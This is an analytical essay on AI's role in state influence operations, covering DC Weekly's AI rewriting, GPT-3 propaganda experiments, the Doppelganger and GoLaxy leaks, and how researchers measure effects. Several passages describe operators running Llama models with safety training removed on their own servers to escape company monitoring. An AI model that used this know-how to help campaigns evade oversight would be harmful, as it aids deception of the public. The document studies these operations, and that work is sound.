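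OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but it fits what the company had seen elsewhere. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to research how to automate phishing emails with DeepSeek. The public traces of the Takaichi campaign fit too. Its author had labelled four of five cartoons on Pixiv as AI-generated, and none appeared to come from OpenAI's models. But none of the three models in the monthly report generates images, so if the labels are right, the operation must have used at least one image generator missing from the user's list.

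When companies that make closed models refuse operators' requests or ban them, they push the operators towards tools the companies can't monitor. With an open-weight model, a company has no account to close and no prompt logs to search. Platforms can still catch the accounts that post the material, as they apparently did with almost 200, but they would learn little about who planned the campaign or what the planners hoped to achieve.

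AI companies can sometimes make connections that nobody else can. After one case in early 2025, Nimmo told Axios that OpenAI could link a set of tweets to a set of web articles only because it had seen the operators' use of AI. That advantage lasts only as long as operators keep using a company's product for some of their work. The Chinese user had no technical need to do so, because a team that already runs Qwen on its own machines could have had Qwen polish its status report. OpenAI would then have seen only a request in mid-October and a refusal.

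## The DCWeekly website and the measured effect of AI

AI companies can't monitor operators who run a model on their own machines, but the text those operators publish sometimes reveals that they used one. In autumn 2023 a news site called DC Weekly posted articles containing notes from a language model about how it had slanted them. Researchers used those notes and the site's archive to compare the propaganda outlet before and after it adopted AI. OpenAI's reports don't allow that comparison because they begin when an operator is already using ChatGPT.

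DC Weekly posed as a Washington news outlet, with invented reporters such as "Jessica Devlin", whom the site billed as a "distinguished and highly acclaimed journalist", according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. To make fabricated stories look respectable, the operation would plant a claim, often about Ukrainian corruption, get other accounts and outlets to repeat it, and then publish it as news on DC Weekly. One false story, that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users and some members of the US Congress. The site also ran thousands of ordinary articles, probably to look like a real news outlet. The BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023.

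### Dating the switch

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, downloaded every post on the site through the built-in public interface of WordPress, its publishing software. They did this after identifying the operation but before anyone announced it, so the operators had no reason yet to delete or alter posts. Judging by WordPress's sequential post numbers, only a handful were missing. The team analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

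Until mid-September, researchers could trace every story to a page on one of a few other sites, mostly The Gateway Pundit, a hard-right American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. DC Weekly copied the text and usually changed little more than the name of the outlet. From 20 September, the sentences in its articles no longer matched text on other sites, although many articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story published that day by Fox News or Russian state media. One article from 20 September carried a notice that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" and might not reflect the views of Fox News.

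The date is solid because the change in wording and the notice point to the same day. The name of the model is less certain, since model output often gives the wrong version and GPT-3 was three years old by then. The site may have used a later OpenAI model.

Other notes revealed some of the instructions. According to one, the article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, and according to another, it favoured Republicans and Donald Trump. The model also scored stories, presumably to help the operators choose what to publish. It gave 75 to a Fox News article about alleged abuses at the American tax agency because the story might damage trust in government.

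### Counting the articles

After switching to AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the switch. Wack and colleagues chose those months as the baseline because output had fallen substantially in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with that slump would have overstated AI's effect. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits one trend to the weeks before a cut-off and another to the weeks after it, then measures the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. It showed a significant jump. The 2.4 figure is safer because the weeks just before the cut-off fell within the slump, so some of the jump may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway.

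It is surprising that AI raised output, because copying an article takes less work than having a model rewrite it. DC Weekly always published a lot, averaging about 660 posts a week over the eight months. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) puts the Internet Research Agency's peak output in 2016 at almost 1,000 pieces a week from a staff of 400, though the staff wrote most of their own material.

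The most likely explanation is that DC Weekly had been short of suitable articles to copy. A site that wants a consistent slant can copy whole articles only from outlets with the same slant. Once a model could add the slant and translate from Russian, the site could also use Fox News and Russian-language state media. If so, AI increased output by giving the site more sources to use, and an operation that already wrote its own articles might not see a similar gain.

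A before-and-after design needs to know what the site would have published in October and November without AI. Nobody can observe that, so the earlier months stand in for it, and the measured ratio combines two things:

observed change (2.4) = effect of AI × effect of everything else that changed

If output would otherwise have stayed the same, AI multiplied it by 2.4. But the war between Israel and Hamas began 17 days after the switch. If the war gave the site's sources so much to report that the site would have posted 1.5 times as much even if it had kept copying articles, AI multiplied output by 1.6. The effect of AI would be smaller still if the operators also got a bigger budget or a new member of staff that September.

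A comparison site would help separate the effect of AI from an increase in news. The obvious candidates are the outlets DC Weekly copied from, since counting their articles over the same months would show how much the news had picked up. Another site run by the same people would be better still if it had kept copying without AI, but DC Weekly was the operation's only outlet that claimed to be American and published constantly. The sister sites that followed also used AI, so they had no earlier period without it.

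Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other internal changes. They support their reading with the leaked scores, which suggest that AI saved time in choosing stories as well as in writing them. The scores are good evidence that the model did useful work, but they don't show how much of the increase it caused. The summer slump is a reason for caution, because the operators cut their output substantially with no change in technology that the researchers could see.

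### Did the site cover more topics?

The team used a topic model, a program that sorts words into groups that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. They set it to find 28 topics and calculated the entropy of each article's mix:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, and it rose for every number of topics tested between 4 and 48. The paper calls this almost twice as high, though 0.45 is about 1.55 times 0.29.

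A bigger problem is that this average measures the range of topics within each article, not across the site. A site with 28 articles, each about a single, different topic, would score 0. If all 28 were half about Ukraine and half about the economy, the site would score 0.69 while covering only two topics. A model told to add cynicism about NATO to a story on another subject would raise the score without adding a topic to the site.

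More direct evidence comes from comparing June with October. The team had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, its confidence that each article fitted a description such as "The text mentions guns". The average rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news, but fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for American domestic news. Guns and crime still rose after the team adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

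That adjustment doesn't cover everything that happened in October, such as the mass shooting in Lewiston, Maine. The site also could have copied Fox News crime reports word for word in June, since a burglary report needs no slant. The new mix of topics may have come from the new sources as much as from the model. Wack and colleagues accept that the change may have been accidental rather than strategic.

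### What readers made of the articles

Publishing more articles wouldn't help the operators much if the quality had collapsed, so the team ran a preregistered survey experiment. They randomly drew ten articles from each period, all mentioning the war in Ukraine so that the change in topics wouldn't distort the result, and agreed on each article's main claim. They recruited 892 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, and excluded eight who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check. The remaining 880 read articles from one period or the other and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with the main claim and how credible they found the website.

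Articles from both periods substantially raised readers' agreement compared with people who hadn't read them. The copied articles did slightly better than the AI-written ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Credibility was almost identical, with a difference of 0.012 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513). That p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.05, which rules out a change of more than about a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale. Readers were no less willing to share the AI-written articles.

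The result is fairly precise for these twenty articles, but the interval reflects only differences between respondents. Ten articles represent thousands, and a different ten might have done better or worse.

The survey also did not compare the same article with and without AI. The earlier articles came from The Gateway Pundit and RT, whose staff write partisan copy professionally, and the later ones were a model's versions of other stories. The result shows that DC Weekly's operators lost little or nothing by changing their whole method, but measuring how well a model writes propaganda would require comparing versions of the same article.

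### Rewriting recovered propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) had already run that test in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian. For each one, they had GPT-3 write three new versions from a sentence or two containing the main point, with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent gave an opinion on four of the six claims without reading anything, then read one article on each of the other two.

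| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's versions, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's versions, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's versions, from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 versions on each subject, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3's raw output had about five sixths of the original's effect (19.1 percentage points against 23). After a person removed the two articles that didn't make the intended point, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

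The last row deserves less weight because "best" there means the version that got the most agreement in the survey, which an operator would have to guess beforehand. Luck also inflates the winner's score. If around 400 people read each version, chance alone would put the highest-scoring of three equally good articles about two points above their average. GPT-3 would still come out ahead after correcting for this, but the original propaganda had only one attempt at each subject.

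Goldstein and colleagues chose each article's main point, gave it to GPT-3, and measured readers' agreement with it. They also acknowledged that this might favour GPT-3 over an original that was arguing for something else, so they asked readers whether the articles were trustworthy and well written. GPT-3's articles scored at least as well as the original propaganda on both, though only 38.7% of readers found the originals trustworthy.

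The method is appealing because a takedown archive preserves the text, and a survey can add data on the effect of reading it. But the survey measures that effect only when researchers make sure that people read an article and question them immediately afterwards. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed money to the wall on the American border with Mexico. Few respondents will have had any view on that, and many may have believed what they had just read. Goldstein and colleagues then told respondents that the articles were propaganda, as ethics required, so they couldn't return a month later to see whether the belief had lasted. The studies that matched Twitter accounts to survey panels, where people came across Russian tweets in the ordinary way, found no detectable change in attitudes.

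### Persuasion results since then

GPT-3 is now several generations old, and Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to do at least as well. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (2025) summarises a larger body of evidence, Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. The meta-analysis found that AI and human communicators did equally well at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing what people said they intended to do. In one-way communication, such as a news site, AI had more effect on behaviour than humans did.

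Willingness to share is an intention, which matters for DC Weekly because intentions and behaviour can evidently change differently. The meta-analysis doesn't settle anything about influence operations, though, since its experiments covered many kinds of persuasion, including live chats. The awards that Reddit users give to people who change their minds are a measure of persuasion closer to ordinary life.

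Telling readers that a machine wrote a text doesn't seem to make it less persuasive, according to *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026). The labels that the European Union's AI Act requires may therefore do little to protect readers. DC Weekly's stray notes were in effect accidental labels, and a reader who noticed one might still have believed the story above it.

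The main thing both surveys of propaganda left out is repetition. They tested the effect of reading an article or two, but an operation can publish hundreds. People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. As *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) explains, campaigns have long exploited this by pasting the same message many times. A model can reword the message each time, so neither readers nor spam filters encounter identical text.

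### Can outsiders repeat the work?

Readers can check these studies much more easily than OpenAI's reports. Wack and colleagues put their data and the twenty survey articles in Harvard's public repository, and Goldstein and colleagues published their data and code. Anyone can recount the articles, try a different baseline or run the survey again. They could also test for a "switch" on dates when nothing happened, to see how often the site's output jumped by itself.

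Collecting the data didn't require help from a platform or an AI company either, because websites are public, but researchers had to do it while the sites were online. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, gathered 2,646 French articles from 84 sites in the network that succeeded DC Weekly. All 84 sites have since shut down, so nobody can gather the articles again, but others can check the public copy.

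Leaked traces of a model were found on 50 of the 84 sites. The most revealing was a model's ten-point checklist of tasks marked as done, published by mistake inside an article. The tasks included rewriting the text in French, removing references to other media, condemning President Emmanuel Macron and the Ukrainian leadership, and writing positively about Vladimir Putin. The checklist comes from one article, but other articles are consistent with it, since only about 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in mainstream French articles on similar subjects.

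They note that their counts of leaks are rougher, because another language model did the counting and nobody checked its results against human judgement. One of their examples of leaked English, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is also standard text in a widely used WordPress add-on, so it may have come from the website's own software.

The French articles also show how hard it is to identify a model from its text. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by a threat intelligence company that calls the network CopyCop, reported that the operators had moved to versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 with the safety training removed, running on their own servers. Icard and colleagues tested this by having seven models rewrite the articles, expecting a model to make fewer changes to text that a model wrote. All three suspected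 Llama models changed the propaganda less than they changed human-written news. So did two unsuspected models, and the effect was strongest for one of those, Mistral. The test supports the view that a machine wrote the articles, but it provides little evidence that the machine was Llama.

### The network behind the site

The network grew quickly after its exposure. Recorded Future counted more than 300 new sites in the first nine months of 2025, under names such as Capital City Daily and in languages including Turkish and Swahili. Of 35 aimed at Americans, only six had published the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 published only rewritten news.

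Most of the extra articles behind the 2.4 figure were filler that made a site look active until the operators needed it. Recorded Future (2024) judged that such articles were unlikely to affect elections as much as the targeted fabrications. AI may therefore have helped mainly by making convincing sites cheap to produce and replace, which a count of articles on one site can't measure.

John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy living in Russia, is at the centre of the network. Recorded Future (2024) described him as DC Weekly's reported owner and noted that he admitted owning some of its successors but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation.

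In November 2026 hackers published files from his computers. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed his work. In 2022 and 2023 a contact there regularly sent him proof of payments for running his fake websites. Earlier press reports had placed this contact in a sabotage unit of Russian military intelligence. Lyndell (2026) portrays him in *Johnny on the spot* as nearly broke and at odds with his patrons, who apparently paid for his servers more reliably than they paid him.

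The files need careful handling because they came from an anonymous source who said they were incomplete. Bernhard (2026) explains in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that the German newsroom CORRECTIV spot-checked them against other data, and that one person confirmed having sent an email found in them. The files include a simulation of the program Dougan built to mass-produce articles with AI.

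Wack and colleagues had to infer everything about the operators from the website, and wrote that they didn't know what its content cost to produce. The payment records cover the year they studied. If bills survive from before and after 20 September 2023, they would show whether the budget grew along with the output. Dougan's messages from that summer might explain the slump. He may have been busy writing the program, in which case the slump was a result of switching to AI.

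## The Social Design Agency leak

Files from another Russian operation had leaked before Dougan's. In September 2024 a group of newsrooms published internal papers from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations company that ran much of the campaign known as Doppelganger.

Doppelganger began in 2022. Its operators cloned the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel*, *Le Monde* and *The Washington Post* at lookalike domains and filled the clones with propaganda articles, some under the names of real reporters. Menus on the cloned pages linked to the real newspaper's site. Anyone who typed only a clone's domain usually got a blank page or an error, so readers had to come through the campaign's Facebook adverts or links posted by fake profiles. An FBI agent described the method in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), which prosecutors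 used to seize 32 domains.

According to *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024), Delfi Estonia, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the German broadcasters NDR and WDR obtained the agency's files and shared them with nine other newsrooms. An anonymous source said the agency's systems had been compromised. The leak contained more than 3,000 files, including 624 planning documents and sets of minutes, 452 cartoons and 480 screenshots of Facebook's advertising tool. It also included reports on thousands of fake comments, a "Register of Fakes and Doppelgangers" with 73 entries, and a promotional video in which the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, wears a hoodie reading "Russian Ideological Troops".

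### Checking that the files are genuine

Ukrinform's *Putin's troll factory leak exposes Russian campaign to undermine Ukraine, manipulate EU* reports that European intelligence officials told the journalists the data was authentic, but the officials gave no public evidence. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) relied partly on the files' metadata, such as creation dates and storage details, and found some of the files still publicly accessible on Yandex's online storage service. Metadata is easy to fake, so it is fairly weak evidence by itself.

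Bouchaud and colleagues got stronger evidence by matching the leaked cartoons to adverts. They could extract the pictures from 6,220 of the thousands of Doppelganger adverts that research groups had already collected from Facebook. They compared these pictures with the cartoons using perceptual hashing, which computes a fingerprint from the broad pattern of an image, so adding a border barely changes the result. The comparison found 76 of the cartoons in 360 adverts. According to the files' dates, the agency had drawn 68% of these cartoons less than a week before the adverts ran. One cartoon, dated 14 November 2023, showed a Ukrainian soldier beside an arm with an American flag on its sleeve. The same day, Facebook ran 12 adverts in which somebody had swapped the American flag for a German one.

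A forger could have copied cartoons from the adverts and backdated them, but would also have had to draw the 376 cartoons that matched no advert. The check relied on copies of the adverts that outsiders had saved, because Meta deletes adverts from its public library a year after they stop running.

The FBI had its own copies of the agency's documents, all obtained before June 2024. They included at least 27 translation invoices that listed files by name. One from December 2023 listed "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles", and the fake *Washington Post* had an article with that headline plus the words "like a House of Cards". The match is good evidence because nobody outside the business was likely to know what a translator had called a file.

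Laine and Morozova had several of the same documents as the FBI. This overlap is a strong check only if the two sets came by different routes. The FBI says only that it obtained its copies lawfully, and both sets might come from one hack. The affidavit also needed to show no more than probable cause, and no defendant has challenged it at trial.

Further support came from a second leak of several dozen files, described in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, May 2026). In chats from that leak, Sofia Zakharova, an official in Russia's presidential administration who oversaw the agency's work, reacted to the 2024 leak by demanding to know why Gambashidze had taken notes at closed-door meetings. She would have had little reason to ask this if the notes were forged. This assumes that the second leak is genuine. Germany's domestic intelligence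 service said it was still assessing it, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*.

### What the agency counted

The files are very probably genuine, but that doesn't make the figures in them true.

| Figure | Who counted | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 33.9 million comments, January to April 2024 | The agency | What counts as a comment, and whether anybody read them |
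| 39,899 "content units" in the same months, including 4,641 videos | The agency | How many people saw each one |
| 15.2 million advert views and 74,000 clicks, May to July 2022 | Facebook, in staff screenshots | What readers thought of the articles |
| More than 86 million views of a false story about a flat in Dubai for Volodymyr Zelensky's mother | An internal report in the second leak | How anybody counted, and whether debunkings are included |

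The 33.9 million comments average about 280,000 a day. The agency's records mention eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". If the eight had written everything themselves, each would have needed to produce more than one comment a second throughout an eight-hour shift. The overall rate is also about 140 times that in a plan for France and Germany, which was 60,000 comments a month across both countries. There were about 850 comments for every piece of content, so software was probably posting the same material repeatedly.

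The agency's total of 33.9 million comments is plausible as a count of automated actions, but it does not measure how many comments people saw. The German foreign ministry found more than 50,000 fake accounts on X that had posted over a million German-language tweets in the four weeks to 20 January 2024. At its claimed rate, the agency would have posted about 7.8 million comments in four weeks, so the German tweets would be roughly an eighth of its output. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, observed that one group of Doppelganger accounts on X typically published posts and another amplified them. If the agency counted every amplification, one message could appear in the total hundreds of times.

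Others have repeated the figure without that caution. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Leaked Kremlin files reveal efforts to sway 2024 EU elections* reports that the agency "generated" the comments. Finabel (2025), a European military organisation, gives the same figures as fact and cites an academic study of the leak for them.

Facebook's figures are more reliable because the agency didn't produce them. They show that about one advert view in 200 led to a click. Bouchaud and colleagues used them to estimate the results of later adverts, for which Facebook discloses reach but not clicks or exact cost. They applied the average price from the 2022 screenshots, $3.22 per thousand accounts reached, to the adverts they had found between August 2023 and October 2024. They estimated that about $331,000 was paid to Meta after the European Union had sanctioned the agency.

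Their margin of error, about $2,300, covers only chance variation between adverts. If Facebook's average price had risen by a quarter since 2022, the true figure would be about $413,000. Their estimate of clicks is less reliable, because they report 123,000 in their summary and 192,000 in their main text without explaining the difference.

In June 2024 staff complained that Facebook had made political advertising impossible in Germany, and noted that their videos were doing well because "our content is cats". A monthly view total that included the cat videos could be high even if nobody had seen any propaganda.

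Some of the agency's targets measured political outcomes rather than its own work. One list of performance indicators defined a project as successful if Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, polled at 20%. Support for the AfD roughly doubled between mid-2022 and late 2023, when Germans were facing high energy prices and arguing about migration, so the party could have reached 20% without the agency's help. After far-right parties gained seats in the European Parliament in 2024, staff declared "a serious success of the campaign in social networks".

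### Exposure as proof of success

From September 2023 the agency's monitoring team collected mentions of Doppelganger in the foreign press for a report showing off the agency's work. One such collection, attached to the affidavit, opens by saying that Western countries are "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". It then quotes 15 publications, including *Wired*, *Le Monde* and one from Meta, which in August 2023 judged this the largest and most aggressive Russian covert operation since 2017. Meta was describing the size of the effort, but here its words read as evidence that the project was effective.

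The list also includes a Microsoft report about celebrities tricked into recording video messages. The quoted passage attributes the deception only to "Russia-aligned influence actors", so the agency may have been taking credit for other people's work, as the Dark Clark operators did.

In another document, staff tried to estimate their share of the misinformation in Europe. They began with Meta's count of misinformation posts for the first half of 2023 (7.4 million in France and 6.8 million in Germany). They then chose one fact-checking organisation in each of four countries, reviewed everything it published from January to September, and calculated the percentage that concerned the agency's content. They concluded that the project had succeeded in France and Germany and recommended expanding in Italy and Spain.

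Fact-checkers choose claims that seem important rather than picking posts at random, so the share of their articles about the agency's fakes may differ from the agency's share of posts. Suppose a French fact-checker published 200 articles and 10 were about the agency's fakes. Applying that 5% to Meta's total would credit the agency with 370,000 posts. If the fact-checker decided to investigate Doppelganger, that estimate could double even if no more people had seen the fakes.

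### Did the agency fool the Kremlin?

Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University who has written a history of disinformation, studied the leaked files for his *Foreign Affairs* article *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024). He argued that the agency had misled its funders as well as its targets, and that anxious Western coverage had done more for the campaign than its own posts had. Officials in Moscow can't easily see what Germans think of a cloned newspaper, and press cuttings from *Le Monde* and a warning from Meta are much more impressive evidence of success than a few hundred clicks. If Rid is right, researchers and officials who exaggerate an operation's importance help it get funding.

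The files support much of this, particularly the list of press cuttings and the fact-checking calculation, but they give less support to the claim that the client was deceived. According to Gambashidze's notes from July 2022, Sergei Kiriyenko, the senior Kremlin official in charge, called the job "an impossible task" and withdrew his agreement to target five countries. Zakharova was hardly a victim either. In September 2023 she boasted at a meeting that Americans had published a made-up story by "our new team" about child abductions. She also had superiors to impress, and may have had little reason to question good news.

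*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) assesses the agency's capabilities from the same leak. They agree that some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency used countermeasures to strengthen its position. But they treat the agency as one part of a long-term state effort, with Doppelganger as only one of its tactics. They write that "being discovered is success", as quoted in onepercentrule's newsletter essay *Weapons of Mass Confusion*.

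Rid's charge of deception therefore depends on what the Kremlin thought it was buying. If it wanted Germans to change their minds about Ukraine, a folder of articles warning about Russian interference was a poor substitute. But a message in the second leak describes the aim as maintaining Russia's image as a superpower, on the grounds that the image grows stronger as Russia takes part in more campaigns around the world. If that was the aim, a front-page story about Russian interference gave the Kremlin roughly what it was paying for.

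There is good evidence that the agency could work fast. Two days after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Doppelganger adverts on Facebook were accusing Ukraine of selling weapons to terrorists, and they reached more than 237,000 accounts. The second leak contains a report on an operation in September 2025 in which men left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. A Serbian court convicted three men over it and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. The event was therefore real, but many files in that leak have no clear author, so Laine and colleagues couldn't always tell whether the agency or somebody else in the Russian state had planned a given operation. The report on the pigs' heads also ends with a long list of press coverage.

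The agency could produce propaganda quickly and get it in front of people. The files contain no evidence that this changed many minds, and the agency's own weak measures suggest that it had no better evidence.

### Cross-checking the use of AI

The leaked files contain little about AI. Minutes from 20 June 2023 mention using ChatGPT to make memes and cartoons in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. ChatGPT couldn't produce pictures until OpenAI added an image generator that autumn, so the staff may have wanted ideas and captions, or may have been using the name loosely for any AI tool.

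The instructions for comments are more suggestive of AI use. One was for a 400-character comment in the voice of a 38-year-old American woman who wanted to cut military aid to Ukraine and Israel. Others were for comments in the voices of a 38-year-old German and a 38-year-old Pole. Laine and Morozova describe these as instructions for "commentators", but the fixed length and stock characters look very much like a prompt for a language model. A person who wrote comments all day would probably not need the age and length specified each time.

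OpenAI's May 2024 report, published four months before the leak, described accounts linked to Doppelganger that had used the company's models to write comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish. The comments appeared on X and 9GAG, a meme-sharing site. The users also had the models translate and edit articles for the operation's websites, write headlines and turn news articles into Facebook posts. OpenAI rated none of the operations in that report above Category Two.

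The two accounts fit together well. The languages match the countries in the agency's minutes, and the instructions called for short comments in the voices of ordinary people. But the translation invoices show that in December 2023 the agency was still paying for work that ChatGPT could do. Perhaps it used AI for only some articles, or perhaps the translators were using ChatGPT themselves.

Other investigators found signs of AI without access to the agency's prompts. Using records that Meta handed over under a warrant, the FBI concluded that the campaign had apparently used AI to make images and videos for adverts attacking American politicians, run by Facebook pages with names like "CNN California". Recorded Future had reported AI-written articles in December 2023, and the agency included that passage in the press cuttings it used as sales material.

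Investigators differ on which activity belongs to the campaign. Recorded Future (2024) tracks some of the activity that OpenAI attributed to Doppelganger as a separate operation, "Undercut", which used AI-enhanced videos. InfoEpi, a research project, published a collection of Doppelganger posts that it had to gather without Twitter's API, and it warns that the collection may include posts by copycats.

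A better-documented case of machine-written comments involves accounts that nobody has publicly tied to the agency. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025), written with the research company OpenMinds, examined 3,634 automated accounts that posted pro-Russian comments on Telegram channels aimed at occupied Ukraine. According to the newsletter essay, they posted more than 316,000 comments with the help of language models. This 16-month total is under 1% of the number the agency claimed for four months.

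None of this shows how much of the agency's output came from AI. Searching OpenAI's records for the thousands of comments in the leaked reports would show the minimum share of them that AI wrote, but nobody has published such a comparison.

### A leak turned into a measurement

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, shows what researchers can learn from a leak when they can check it against public posts. It found that the government fabricated posts to distract people rather than to argue with them. Many people had believed that the government paid commenters 50 cents a post to argue with its critics, which earned the commenters the name "50 cent party". The study used emails from the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district of Ganzhou in southern China, which somebody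 put online in 2014. Commenters had used the emails to report their finished posts, much as the agency's staff reported theirs.

King, Pan and Roberts extracted nearly 44,000 posts from more than 2,000 emails. They assumed that the emails covered most of the office's work. Commenters might also have reported posts they never made, so the researchers looked for the posts on public websites and identified accounts behind them. When they sorted the posts by content, they found that most praised China, the party or its heroes and hardly any argued with anyone, contrary to what journalists and most scholars had believed.

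Many of the fake accounts in Zhanggong had few followers and did little except comment on local government pages. Because one district might be unusual, the researchers searched other counties for similar accounts. This assumes that other propaganda offices worked in much the same way.

They tested the assumption by asking. Using pseudonymous accounts, they sent private messages that praised a person's comments and asked whether the person had experience of guiding public opinion online. About 59% of the suspected commenters who answered said yes. That would mean little by itself, because people lie and misunderstand questions. But the team also put the question to commenters known from the leak, of whom about 57% said yes, and to comparison groups, where only around a fifth did. If s is the share of suspects who really were government commenters, the expected rate is:

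share saying yes = 0.57 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

If only half the suspects had been genuine, about 39% would have said yes. The observed 59% implies that nearly all of them were genuine. This assumes that commenters elsewhere were as candid as those in Zhanggong, and that the people who replied were similar to those who didn't.

Finally, they scaled up Zhanggong's output by assuming that fabricated posts made up the same share of all social media posts across the country. That gave about 448 million fabricated posts a year, including roughly one in every 178 posts on commercial social media sites. This is the weakest step, because the survey supported the method of finding commenters but didn't test whether other offices were equally busy. If Zhanggong's office was twice as productive as the average, the total would be nearer 224 million. After a draft reached the press, the *Global Times*, a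 newspaper run by the Communist Party, published an editorial that the researchers read as confirming the practice.

The agency's fact-checking calculation also scaled up a small sample to a national total, but nobody tested whether the sample was representative.

Bouchaud and colleagues partly linked the Social Design Agency leak to the campaign's visible output by matching cartoons to adverts, and they estimated the adverts' cost. The 76 cartoons appeared in only about 6% of the adverts the researchers could examine, so the leaked drawings account for little of that output. The comments would be harder to match because platforms have removed many of the accounts and X no longer gives researchers the cheap access it once did.

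When an operation uses AI, researchers also have to find out which texts came from a model. Zhanggong's emails were enough to show that a post was fabricated, but a contractor's list of comments doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote each one. If the operators ran an open-weight model, the evidence would have to be in the leak itself, and leaks rarely include it. The GoLaxy papers, for example, are mostly plans and sales documents.

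The national total is the hardest part to reproduce. Zhanggong was one of nearly 3,000 counties and districts, many with offices doing the same job for the same party, so one office could reasonably represent the others. The Social Design Agency is one of an unknown number of contractors and has its own clients and methods. Even with a perfect count of its AI-written comments, researchers would not know how many other companies were doing the same work.

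## The GoLaxy documents

The GoLaxy documents are the best-known leak from a Chinese influence contractor. They mostly concern work that people hoped to sell, whereas many of the Social Design Agency's files recorded work it had already done. GoLaxy, a Beijing company that sells software for tracking public opinion, grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2025 a colleague sent a link to Brett Goldstein, a former US defence official at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. (He isn't the Goldstein whose team tested GPT-3's propaganda on readers.) The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how he checked the link for malware, found a set of PDFs in Mandarin and pasted chunks of them into a language model to identify them. He then brought in Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist at Vanderbilt, who was sceptical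 at first.

The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the leaker appears to have been an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions. Employees can copy only files they have access to, so the collection may represent one department better than the whole company. Its 399 pages include speeches, slides, software specifications, research proposals and a weekly report on Taiwanese politics. Most pages are undated, and the Times found that most of the dated ones came from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

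Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*, an open archive at Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security, is hard to read. The papers are in Chinese, and most pages are images without searchable text. Some papers also replace sensitive words with initials, such as "QB" for *qingbao* (intelligence), which can confuse translation software.

### The pitch

The archive includes two scripts for speeches to leaders of the Academy of Sciences about GoPro, a "smart propaganda system". Both describe Hong Kong's national security law as recent, which probably dates them to the second half of 2020. One speaker represents a laboratory at the Institute of Computing Technology, so the scripts aren't purely company documents. According to the scripts, GoLaxy's system works in four steps.

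1. **Monitoring.** The system collects material on places such as Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States, groups it into the day's main political events, and estimates where media outlets and social media accounts stand on each one.
2. **Choosing targets.** It picks out the people who matter in a debate. In the speakers' main example, it started with 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users and found more than 3,000 key participants and 100 opinion leaders in the argument over the security law. It then profiled their habits and political leanings.
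3. **Generating content.** It suggests how to continue a sentence, finds material to reuse, rewrites a draft in several ways and helps with longer texts.
4. **Distribution.** It posts, comments and reposts in bulk through fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, all run from one control panel.

The writing tools were designed to help a human author, and the scripts predate ChatGPT by about two years. The tools do much less than the AI personas described in later press coverage. Those personas study a person and adapt to them in conversation.

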